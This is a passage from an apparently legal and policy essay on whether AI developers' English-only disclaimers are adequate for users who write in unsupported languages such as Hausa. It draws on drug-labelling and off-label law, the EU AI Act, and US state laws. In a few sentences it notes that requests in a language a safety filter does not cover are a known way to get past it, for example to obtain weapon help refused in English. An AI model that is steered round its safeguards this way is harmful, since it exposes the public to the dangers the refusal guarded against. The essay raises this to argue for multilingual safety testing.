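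For other consumer goods, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) sets the general safety rules, which have applied since 13 December 2024, according to European Union guidelines. Manufacturers must provide safety information in a language "which can be easily understood by consumers", as quoted in Compliance Gate's *EU GPSR Label Template*, unless people can use the product safely without it. Each national government decides which language qualifies. Germany's product safety law, quoted in BAM's *European Regulation*, requires instructions in German where people need them to use a product safely.

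These rules reach far more people than the American ones, but they require the language of the country, even if the reader doesn't know it. A Turkish speaker in Berlin who reads no German gets a German leaflet. Nigeria's official language is English, so under a rule modelled on Europe's, an English warning could be enough there even though the mother could not read it.

### Applying the *Ramirez* reasons to a chatbot

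Lack of space was a serious problem for Plough, which had to fit every warning onto the same small package without knowing who would buy it. A chatbot can show each user a warning in only the language that user writes in. The mother in the example would see one short message in Hausa rather than a leaflet in 148 languages, which may be unreadable.

Cost is a weaker objection too. A 50-word emergency message in 200 languages comes to 10,000 words, a small translation job for a company that trains large models. Checking the translations and keeping local referral details up to date would cost more. A two-person start-up might reasonably object to doing this alone, but a developer could prepare the messages once and supply them to every deployer.

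The FDA wanted uniform warnings so that every buyer of a drug would get the same clear message. Chatbots give different answers to the same question even in English, so uniformity is a weak reason for their developers to warn only in English. A fixed message in each language would make the warnings more uniform than they are now.

The argument for leaving the matter to legislatures is harder to assess. *Ramirez* rested on statutes and regulations that specified English for drug labels. If no comparable rule specifies the language of a chatbot's warnings, a court has no legislative standard to adopt and would ordinarily ask a jury what a reasonable company would have done, which helps the injured person. But the judges' worry about their own competence would remain, because without a statute they would have to decide which languages to require and how good the translation must be. A cautious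 court might again leave those decisions to lawmakers.

Legislators and regulators sometimes require warnings in more than one language. *In Compliance* notes that federal rules require English and Spanish warnings and symbols on charcoal for grilling, and that California requires a bilingual label with a symbol on five-gallon buckets. Such rules are far easier to make for a simple, deadly danger and two languages than for conversations with a model about any subject in any language.

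Translation errors are the most serious remaining difficulty. A model that writes unreliable Hausa may also get a warning wrong, and a mistranslated danger sign could reassure a parent who ought to be alarmed. A company that volunteers a faulty translation may also take on a new legal risk. It is safer to have a person translate a fixed message and a local clinician check it. The FDA has done this on a very small scale. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Drugs; Spanish-language version*, it prescribes "Solamente Rx" as the Spanish for "Rx only" because translations might otherwise range from literal to loose.

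People speak about 7,000 languages, many with no settled spelling and few professional translators. Requiring a checked warning in every one would be unreasonable, so somebody has to decide which languages to cover, as part of deciding which safeguards each group of users is owed. The product also has to recognise the user's language. Checking the model's reply as well as the question would help, since the reply is usually longer, but this check would fail when Llama answered a Hausa question in Swahili.

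### What an English disclaimer can do

The firm that built the mother's chatbot could read the English disclaimer in Meta's model card, or hire someone who could, so it would struggle to argue that the language of the warning excused it. A user who does not read English cannot learn about the risk from that disclaimer. A court might still call an English warning adequate, as the Eleventh Circuit did in *Farias*, but that decides who should bear the loss and does not mean the user knew about the risk.

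A developer could reply that many Hausa speakers read English, and that others can ask someone who does. Courts faulted both Farias and Jorge's mother for not seeking help. But each of them was holding a package covered in words she knew she could not read, which gave her a reason to ask. The mother using the chatbot sees only fluent Hausa, so nothing on her screen suggests that she needs a translator.

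Showing the English disclaimer under each Hausa answer would at least give a user who can't read it a reason to ask somebody what it meant. But a deployer whose chatbot has just recommended a medicine in Hausa would have trouble explaining why the warning had to be in English.

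## How medicine handles drugs used off-label

An approved medicine's official label lists the conditions, patients and doses that a regulator has reviewed. Doctors often prescribe drugs outside those limits, which is called off-label use. A drug company does not break the law merely because doctors do this, and an AI developer might argue that it should be treated the same way when people use its model in an unlisted language. But drug companies still have several duties to off-label patients. Their legal protection also rests on the assumption that a regulator has reviewed the drug and a doctor has chosen it for the patient, and most chatbot users have neither safeguard.

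### Who may do what in the United States

A company needs evidence that a new drug is safe and effective for a particular use before the FDA will approve it. Once the drug is on sale, doctors may prescribe it for other uses if they judge that it suits the patient, and the FDA generally does not interfere. The FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) suggests that this may be most common when a disease has no proven treatment or a patient has tried all the approved treatments.

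The manufacturer has less freedom. It may not sell a drug for an unapproved use, even if the FDA has approved the same drug for something else. The FDA judges this by the drug's intended use, which it infers from what the company says and does. If a sales representative recommends an asthma drug for premature labour, that is evidence that the company intends it for that use too. American law restricts off-label promotion mainly in this indirect way.

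Companies long worried that knowing about off-label prescribing could put them in legal trouble. The old regulation on intended use required a company to provide adequate labelling for any other use it knew about. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* describes how the FDA proposed deleting that requirement in 2015 and eventually did so. Under the amended rule, published in the Federal Register as *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021), a company is not considered to intend a new use of an approved drug "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers prescribe the drug that way. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), an advocacy group, reads the FDA's comments as extending this to sales data that reveal off-label demand.

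The FDA rejected requests from some commenters to drop the word "solely" or to consider only promotion, so a company's knowledge of off-label use can still count alongside other evidence. Sales visits to doctors whose patients fall outside the approved group could help to prove a new intended use, but would not prove it on their own. By the same reasoning, Meta's knowledge that people used Llama in Hausa would not by itself show that it intended them to. Meta's promotion of Llama 4's 200 training languages would be more relevant evidence.

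### What a company may say about unapproved uses

Free speech protections limit the government's power to punish off-label promotion. Alfred Caronia, a sales representative, promoted the narcolepsy drug Xyrem for unapproved uses, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug. The Second Circuit overturned the conviction in *United States v. Caronia* (2012). Gordon Rees' *Federal Appeals Court Strikes Down Criminal Conviction for Off-Label Drug Promotion* (2012) quotes the majority as holding that the government cannot prosecute companies or their representatives "for speech promoting the lawful, off-label use of an FDA-approved drug".

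The government had argued that Caronia's words were only evidence of how the company intended the drug to be used. Judge Livingston agreed in her dissent, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Conviction for Truthful Off-Label Promotion of FDA-Approved Drug*. The majority thought the government had punished the speech itself. The distinction matters because the FDA relies heavily on companies' words to infer intended use. But the ruling binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it does not protect false or misleading claims. When the FDA amended its rule nine years later, some commenters raised free speech objections again, and the agency kept its approach.

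*Caronia* would give little help to an AI developer sued by an injured user, because it concerns what the government may prosecute and does not decide what a company owes to someone its product harms.

In January 2025 the FDA published guidance for companies on sending doctors scientific information about unapproved uses of their products. A company may share journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from digital reference services, and may add its own presentation of them. The information must be truthful and scientifically sound, and doctors must be able to see its weaknesses. If a company follows the recommendations, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance is not binding, and the FDA issued it as "not for current implementation" until the government's budget office decided on its information-collection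 requirements. It covers only communication with health care providers, so companies cannot rely on it when addressing patients.

The FDA gives two reasons for caution that also apply to language models. Evidence that a drug is safe and effective for one use does not guarantee that it is safe and effective for another, just as good results in English do not guarantee safe answers in Hausa. An ineffective treatment can also harm patients by keeping them from a better one. The mother in Nigeria could lose hours this way by giving her child chloroquine, even if the drug itself did no damage.

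### How common off-label prescribing is, and how risky

About one in five American prescriptions is off-label, according to a federal health agency quoted by the Washington Legal Foundation. That agrees with the best-known study, which David Radley, Stan Finkelstein and Randall Stafford published in 2006. For 160 drugs in a 2001 survey of office-based doctors, they compared the diagnoses doctors recorded with the drugs' approved uses. Of an estimated 725 million uses, about 150 million, or 21%, were off-label. About 73% of the off-label uses had little or no scientific support. The data are old, and comparing diagnoses would miss drugs that doctors prescribed for the approved condition at an unapproved dose.

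A drug can work well for a use that nobody has studied properly, so Tewodros Eguale and colleagues measured the harm from off-label use directly. In 2016 they reported on 46,021 adults in Quebec who had started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. The patients' doctors recorded electronically why they prescribed each drug and why they stopped it. Patients had 19.7 adverse events for every 10,000 months of off-label treatment, compared with 12.5 for approved use. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that the rate was 44% higher for off-label use.

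The increase came mainly from off-label uses without strong evidence, for which the adjusted rate was 54% higher than for approved use. For off-label uses with strong evidence, the rate was not clearly different. Sicker patients may have been more likely to receive unproven treatments, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. Still, the results suggest that the evidence behind a use matters more than whether it appears on the label. Claude's strong exam scores in Yoruba suggest the same is probably true of languages.

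### Warnings about uses the company never approved

A manufacturer must sometimes warn about a dangerous off-label use on the drug's label. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the company must add a warning about a significant hazard "as soon as there is reasonable evidence" that the drug causes it, without waiting for proof. The FDA may also require a specific warning about an unapproved use if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and it carries a significant risk.

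The FDA may also require a drug's label to state that evidence of safety or effectiveness for a condition is lacking. It may do so when people commonly use the drug for that condition, or commonly believe it works, but most of the evidence shows that it is ineffective or that its benefits do not generally outweigh its risks.

The asthma drug terbutaline shows how slowly warnings can change practice. The FDA approved it in 1974. Two years later, a small Swedish study suggested that it could stop premature labour, and doctors began using it for that purpose. In 1982 an American team tried to replicate the study and found no benefit. The FDA asked manufacturers in the 1990s to apply for approval of short-term use in limited circumstances, but none obtained it. In 1997 the agency wrote to professional organisations, saying that prolonged treatment had no documented benefit and that nobody had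 adequately established its safety.

Terbutaline's label eventually stated that the drug "has not been approved and should not be used" to stop labour (FDA, 2011). Some doctors continued to use it for weeks at a time, often through a pump that patients wore at home. In February 2011, after finding reports of 16 maternal deaths between 1976 and 2009, the FDA (2011) required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, against prolonged use. The reports cannot show how often the drug caused a death, since other deaths may have gone unreported and some of these women might have died anyway.

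Even then, the FDA left doctors free to inject terbutaline briefly in hospital when they judged that it would help a particular woman. Delaying labor by two days can allow enough time to move her to a hospital with better newborn care. The agency separated a dangerous practice from a sometimes useful one. Blocking all Hausa questions because a model gives poor medical advice in Hausa would be much cruder.

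Terbutaline's old label was clearer than most AI disclaimers, and its readers were professionals trained to use such labels, but they kept using the drug off-label. A sentence in a model card is unlikely to do more to prevent unsupported uses of a model.

The European medicines directive that governs the language of labels also requires a company to promptly give regulators new information that affects a drug's benefits and risks. This includes data on use outside the drug's authorisation and studies in patient groups that the authorisation does not cover. Harm from off-label use also counts as an adverse reaction, so a company cannot ignore a report just because the doctor departed from the label.

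### Two lawsuits over off-label harm

In 1983 an Illinois eye doctor, Michael Davis, was injecting the steroid Depo-Medrol near Meyer Proctor's eye when the needle entered the eyeball, and Proctor lost the sight in that eye. The FDA had not approved the drug for use around the eye, but its manufacturer, Upjohn, had helped doctors who were trying it there and had received reports of harm. In *Proctor v. Davis*, decided in 1997, an Illinois appeals court upheld Upjohn's liability for failing to warn doctors adequately but greatly reduced the punitive damages. Because Upjohn had encouraged the use, the case is weaker authority against a company that only knew of an unapproved use.

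The Supreme Court of California's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017) concerned the drug terbutaline. In September 2007 doctors prescribed it to a woman pregnant with twins, who were later diagnosed with autism. The twins' lawsuit alleged that Novartis knew or should have known that terbutaline could damage a fetus's brain and had failed to warn of this on the label. It also alleged that by 2001 nearly half of all terbutaline prescriptions were for premature labour.

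The Supreme Court of California held that a brand-name manufacturer owes a duty of care to people who take the generic version of its drug, as the mother had. It reasoned that federal law requires generic manufacturers to copy the brand-name label, and only the brand-name manufacturer can strengthen a warning on its own initiative. Novartis had sold its rights to the brand-name version, Brethine, in 2001, but the court held that a company's liability for its own negligence does not automatically end when it sells the drug.

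The court decided only that the family could make a claim, not that terbutaline had caused the twins' autism or that Novartis had been negligent. Most courts elsewhere in the United States have refused to hold brand-name manufacturers liable for injuries from generic drugs.

A lawyer might compare generic drugs to copies of an open-weight model, since every copy starts with the weaknesses the developer left in the model. The comparison is useful but inexact, because a generic manufacturer is not allowed to write its own warning, whereas a firm that downloads Llama can add warnings, filters and further training. *T.H.* would be more persuasive where only the developer could have known about a hazard or fixed it.

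### Children, a group long left off the label

Children are the off-label patients who most resemble speakers of languages a model does not officially support. Manufacturers knew that doctors would give their drugs to children but tested the drugs mostly on adults. In the early 1990s, about four in five American drug labels either disclaimed use in children or gave no dose for them. A doctor treating a child had to withhold such a drug or estimate a dose from the adult one.

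Estimating a child's dose was risky because children's bodies handle drugs differently from adults'. In the 1950s, newborns died after doctors gave them the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which their immature livers could not clear quickly enough. An estimate can also be too low. Researchers who tested the epilepsy drug gabapentin in children found that those under five needed a higher dose for their weight than older children.

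Congress first encouraged paediatric drug studies with a reward. Since 1997, a manufacturer that carries out the studies the FDA asks for can get six more months of market exclusivity, which delays generic competitors. The company gets this whatever the studies find, because doctors also need to know when a drug fails in children. The extra exclusivity is valuable because it covers sales to adults too.

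In 1998 the FDA added a legal requirement to test drugs in children, but a federal court struck it down in 2002 because Congress had not given the agency the necessary power. Congress granted that power in the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. A company that seeks approval for a new drug, or for a new use of an old one, generally has to study it in children with the same condition unless the FDA waives or postpones the study. The European Union has combined a testing requirement with a six-month reward since 2007.

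Companies do not have to repeat every adult trial in children. If a disease and a drug's effects are similar enough in both groups, the FDA can accept the adult evidence that the drug works, usually alongside studies of dosing and safety in children. Similarly, a developer might reasonably assume that a model's accuracy on malaria questions carries over from English to another language if the model does well on exams in that language. The developer would still need to check whether the model recognises an emergency described in that language.

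By the early 2020s, the FDA had counted more than 1,000 label changes made under these laws to add information about children. Some gave an approved use and dose for children, while others reported that the drug did not work or had particular risks.

Critics argue that the reward is poorly targeted. In 2007 Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated its value for nine drugs, net of study costs, at between a loss of $8.9 million and a gain of $507.9 million. Because the value depends largely on adult sales, companies have the most reason to test best-selling drugs, which may not be the ones children most need. The testing requirement has a related weakness, since it generally follows the conditions companies want to treat in adults.

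Enforcement has also been slow, and manufacturers have less reason to hurry once a drug is on the market. Thomas Hwang and colleagues reported in 2019 that companies had completed only about a third of the 222 paediatric studies that the FDA had required after approving drugs between 2007 and 2014.

Similar problems would probably arise with languages. A reward tied to revenue would encourage developers to test Japanese before Hausa, and developers might leave promises to test after release unfulfilled for years. But the history of paediatric testing weakens the argument that a company has done enough by stating that it did not study a group. Legislators in the United States and the European Union decided that such a statement was inadequate when the group would clearly use the product anyway.

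### The doctor between the company and the patient

In most American states, a prescription drug manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by adequately informing the prescribing doctor. Lawyers call this the learned intermediary doctrine. The doctor knows the patient and can weigh the drug's risks for that person, so the company does not usually have to warn the patient as well. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) explains that the doctor then has to pass on the warnings, and that patients can enforce that duty through malpractice and informed-consent claims.

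Etkin and Joralemon think the doctrine may still protect a developer whose AI works behind a clinician. For example, a hospital's system might flag a drug interaction and leave the doctor to decide what to do. If the developer has warned the doctor properly, the patient may have no failure-to-warn claim against it.

Even then, the doctor may be unable to check the advice. The doctrine presumes that doctors have the training to interpret a manufacturer's warnings. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) points out that a busy clinician may be less able than the developer to detect fluent but invented evidence from a model. A doctor who cannot read Hausa also could not tell whether a chatbot had correctly summarised what a Hausa-speaking patient wrote.

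When a chatbot advises a patient directly, there is no doctor for the developer to warn. Etkin and Joralemon write that courts have consistently held that a manufacturer owes its duty directly to the patient when there is no learned intermediary. Current lawsuits over medical advice show that the legal theory that will apply to AI developers in that position is still unsettled.

One of the cases they cite, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, closely resembles the example of the Nigerian mother. In 1970 a nurse at a Texas clinic gave an oral polio vaccine to eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who then developed polio. The nurse had read the warning that Wyeth, the manufacturer, put in the package, but did not pass it on. Anita's mother, whose first language was Spanish, had signed a form releasing the state from liability, which she either had not read or could not understand. In 1974 the Fifth Circuit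 held that Wyeth had a duty to see that the warning reached her, because it could foresee that clinics would give out the vaccine without a doctor assessing each patient.

Wyeth's package insert resembles Meta's model card in that both reached an organisation that did not pass on the warning. Under *Reyes*, the manufacturer could not treat the nurse as a learned intermediary just because she had the insert, since somebody had to use medical judgment on the patient's behalf. A start-up that connects Llama to a messaging app does not make that kind of judgment for its users.

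Patients act on chatbots' advice. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those users had changed their medication because of it. In an experiment they also cite, people could not reliably distinguish inaccurate AI answers from doctors' answers and trusted both about equally. They describe a 2024 study in which nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers were incomplete or wrong. In one answer, ChatGPT wrongly reported no interaction between the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid and the blood-pressure drug verapamil, which together can cause dangerously low blood pressure. Because of the study's age, its error rate is weak evidence about current frontier models, but people still use small models that make many mistakes.

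Etkin and Joralemon suggest that doctors routinely ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about medicines or symptoms. They do not conclude that patients should stop using chatbots this way, since some cannot reach or afford a doctor. The doctors' questions could catch some mistakes, but they would not help a mother who consults a chatbot because she has no doctor.

### Which duties carry over

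Chatbot users also usually lack the protection of regulatory approval. When someone takes a drug off-label, a regulator has at least examined its ingredients, usual doses and common side effects. The FDA's rule about mere knowledge applies only to products that companies can already legally sell for at least one medical use, and only to uses that health care providers choose. A developer whose unreviewed chatbot was used by a member of the public would meet neither condition.

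The rules for drugs therefore carry over unevenly.

| Rule for drugs | Should it apply to unsupported languages and uses? |
|---|---|
| Warn of a serious hazard in a common off-label use before anyone has proved the cause | Yes, and the warning has to reach the user if no professional is involved |
| State that evidence is lacking when people wrongly believe a use is safe or effective | Yes, because a fluent answer can create the same false belief |
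| Tell regulators about use outside the authorisation | In principle, though developers know less about downloaded models and may have no regulator to tell |
| Test the product in a known group that the original trials left out | In part, starting with the most serious risks |
| Do not treat knowledge of off-label use as proof of intent | Only where a professional chooses the use and somebody independent has reviewed the product |
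| Let a warning to the professional replace a warning to the patient | Only where a qualified person checks the model's answers |
| Obtain approval before selling the product for each new use | No, at least not for every language |

A rule that required separate approval for each language would do more harm than good. It would delay recipes and homework help along with medical advice, and developers might respond by blocking languages with few speakers. It would also be hard to write, because people can ask a chatbot about anything, whereas a drug has a limited number of plausible uses. Approval makes more sense for a narrow product, such as an app sold to recommend children's medicine doses.

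Developers can fairly point out that off-label prescribing often helps patients and may be the best option a doctor has. The same is true of using a model in an unsupported language. A health worker in Kano who knows the national malaria guidelines could use an imperfect Hausa model to draft a leaflet, then correct its mistakes before any parent saw it. The developer could reasonably rely on a clear warning to that health worker, but not if a clinic put the same model on a public website and let parents ask it for doses.

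## What AI-specific rules say about unintended use and language

A drug regulator can approve a medicine for particular conditions, but people can use AI products for almost anything, in almost any language found on the web. Few AI rules mention language. Some aim to prevent catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and apply whatever language that person writes in. Others protect individual users, and a developer's stated purposes or list of supported languages can affect its duties under them.

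### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for tasks listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage.

Under the Act, a company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name is a "provider", even if it built the system on someone else's model. If the mother's chatbot were sold in Europe, the firm behind it would be the provider of the system and Meta the provider of the underlying model. A "deployer" is an organisation, such as a clinic, that uses the system in its work.

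A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, "including the specific context and conditions of use". Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose which "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*). Misuse in this sense implies no blame. If a provider lists the supported languages as a condition of use, someone who writes in another language is misusing the system.

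Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The original text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator*, is somewhat unclear about which of these risks the provider must then address. One clause requires precautions against risks that arise in intended use, while another calls for reducing all the evaluated risks through design as far as technically feasible.

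Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications and supports only German and English, and an applicant in Berlin submits a CV in Turkish. The software is high-risk because it ranks job applications, whether or not it supports Turkish. The provider should expect some Turkish CVs and work out what the software does with them. The software might send them to a human recruiter instead of giving them a meaningless score.

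Under Article 13, the provider must also give deployers clear instructions describing foreseeable misuse that could endanger people. A recital adds that the instructions should be in a language the deployers can easily understand, as determined by the country concerned. The employer in Berlin would therefore get instructions in German, while the applicant would get no instructions.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

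| Part of the AI Act | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems for the tasks in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
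| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Excluding high-risk uses

Because the high-risk category depends on intended purpose, a provider can stay out of it by excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) restrict this option. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service would not count if the provider's examples or advertising promoted the excluded use. The provider has to state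 the limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all its materials.

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar, since many companies market general-purpose AI for work such as recruitment. But in CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, Dessislava Savova of the law firm Clifford Chance suggests providers could argue that failing to prevent a use is different from designing a system for it.

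Savova's argument has some support in the Act, which defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies. But a company that advertises help with "any task" has arguably specified a great deal. The Commission's reading is harder to defend when a provider doesn't mention hiring at all, because it treats silence as intent. American drug law is more lenient towards a manufacturer that merely knows of off-label use.

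The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to publish a final version by the end of the year.

A provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses, and advertises accordingly, can probably keep its system out of the high-risk category even if it expects some customers to ignore the exclusion. The Article 9 duty to study foreseeable misuse then doesn't apply, because it covers only high-risk systems. This is a serious weakness for people who use a product outside its stated purpose. A European version of the mother's chatbot might be high-risk if the firm advertised it as a way to decide whether a child needs a hospital. If the firm sold it as a general assistant and consistently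 excluded medical use, it probably would not be, even if parents asked it about fevers every day.

### Companies that change the purpose

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose systems can be hard to discern, so it may not be obvious when this has happened.

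The Omnibus requires the original provider to share technical documents with the new provider, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the access needed for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Here a disclaimer has a direct and troubling legal effect. A start-up that ignores the exclusion is probably the company that most needs to know how the system fails. The original provider can fairly reply that it should not have to help a customer do something it prohibited. Still, it could disclose a known danger without helping with the rest of the project, as drug companies must for some serious hazards of off-label use.

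### A ban that covers prohibited uses

The newest part of the Act gives disclaimers much less weight. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers apps built for "nudification". It also covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, "taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider cannot comply just by prohibiting these images in its terms.

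The provision does not mention language, but it could easily matter. According to the recitals, safeguards should account for foreseeable attempts to get around them. Asking in a language the filter does not cover is a well-known method, so a provider that tested its filter only in English would have a weak defence if a request in Turkish produced the image. The recitals also take into account how a provider released its system, since the developer of an open-weight model cannot correct copies people have already downloaded.

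Lawmakers limited this rule to a narrow and severe harm. It requires a provider to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable result, whatever its terms of use say. A similar rule could cover chatbots that miss medical emergencies, but the Act does not contain one.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models such as Llama, which apply whether or not the model has a high-risk purpose. Under Commission guidelines, a model that generates text usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, so even this small model qualifies.

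Article 53 requires the developer to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they comply, includes a documentation form. IBF Solutions' *Model Documentation Form* reproduces this form, which has fields for the acceptable use policy and the intended uses. Developers must also publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission's template for it includes a description of the languages in the data. A reader can therefore learn that the training data included some Hausa, but not whether anyone tested the model's safety in Hausa.

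Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. If Muse Glimmer qualifies for this exemption, Meta does not have to give European companies more information about its languages than the vague model card contains. Llama's more restrictive licence probably disqualifies it from this exemption too.

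A company that fine-tunes a model for a new language seldom becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this happens only if the modification is large enough, and the Commission's rough threshold is a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning Llama to improve its Hausa would normally take far less computing than that. The company could still be the provider of the product it built with the model.

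Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and reduce that risk and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) singles out four risks, none of which covers a model recommending the wrong malaria drug: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

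These duties still give developers a reason to test in many languages. If a model refuses to help build a weapon when asked in English but helps when asked in Hausa, the public faces the same danger as if it had helped in English. Testing only in English could miss this.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, but the Act still binds it. Signing does not guarantee compliance. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only official harmonised standards create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

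Enforcement has so far focused on risks from frontier models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

### The language list in California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks. A short transparency rule in SB 53 also bears directly on unsupported languages and uses. A developer releasing a new frontier model must publish the model's supported languages, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, and can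 do so in a model card.

SB 53 requires developers to publish the languages their frontier models support, so researchers don't have to guess, as they did with Gemma and Gemini. If Meta's Muse Spark is a frontier model under SB 53, Meta has to publish a list of supported languages, which its product page doesn't include.

SB 53 does not define "supported", however, so readers could not tell whether a developer had done any safety testing in a listed language. The rule also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 140 times the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B, so it would not cover the kind of small model most likely to be running in a cheap phone app.

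Under SB 53, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including failure to publish a required document. The law gives injured users no right to sue. The list could still help them under ordinary consumer protection law, because a lawyer can compare this dated public statement with the company's advertising.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A comparable Illinois law takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework will examine other languages only if the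 framework covers them, so these laws offer little to someone who gets bad medical advice in Hausa.

### Companion chatbots

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, a chatbot described as a work assistant could be covered if people can also use it as a companion.

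SB 243 requires the company to have a protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law makes no exception for users who write in an unsupported language. On a plain reading, a company whose detector works only in English breaks the law when it fails to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts in Russian. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

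The law does not require the referral to be written in the user's language or to point to a service that operates in it. A Russian speaker in Los Angeles could receive an English message with the number of an English-speaking counsellor. If Viktoria, the Ukrainian in the BBC's report, had lived in California, this law would have addressed her situation more directly than SB 53. New York has required companion chatbots to have a similar crisis protocol since November 2025.

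### Bills in Congress

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is the federal bill most relevant to disclaimers. It would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm from unreasonable design or inadequate warnings. It would also void contract terms that waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability. A deployer that substantially changed a system or intentionally misused it could be liable as a developer.

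The bill would make it harder for developers to rely on broad exclusions like those in the Llama 2 licence. It would not settle whether an English warning is adequate for a Hausa speaker, or whether fine-tuning a model in Hausa counts as a substantial change.

Three newer proposals, none of them law, focus on frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up federal evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Unintended actions differ from unintended use, because a model can act in ways its developer never wanted even when a customer uses it as advertised.

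### The New Delhi commitments

The most direct promise about language is in a voluntary agreement, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which companies signed at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

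One commitment is to share anonymised, aggregated evidence of how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", aims to make AI systems effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", according to the Indian ministry, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

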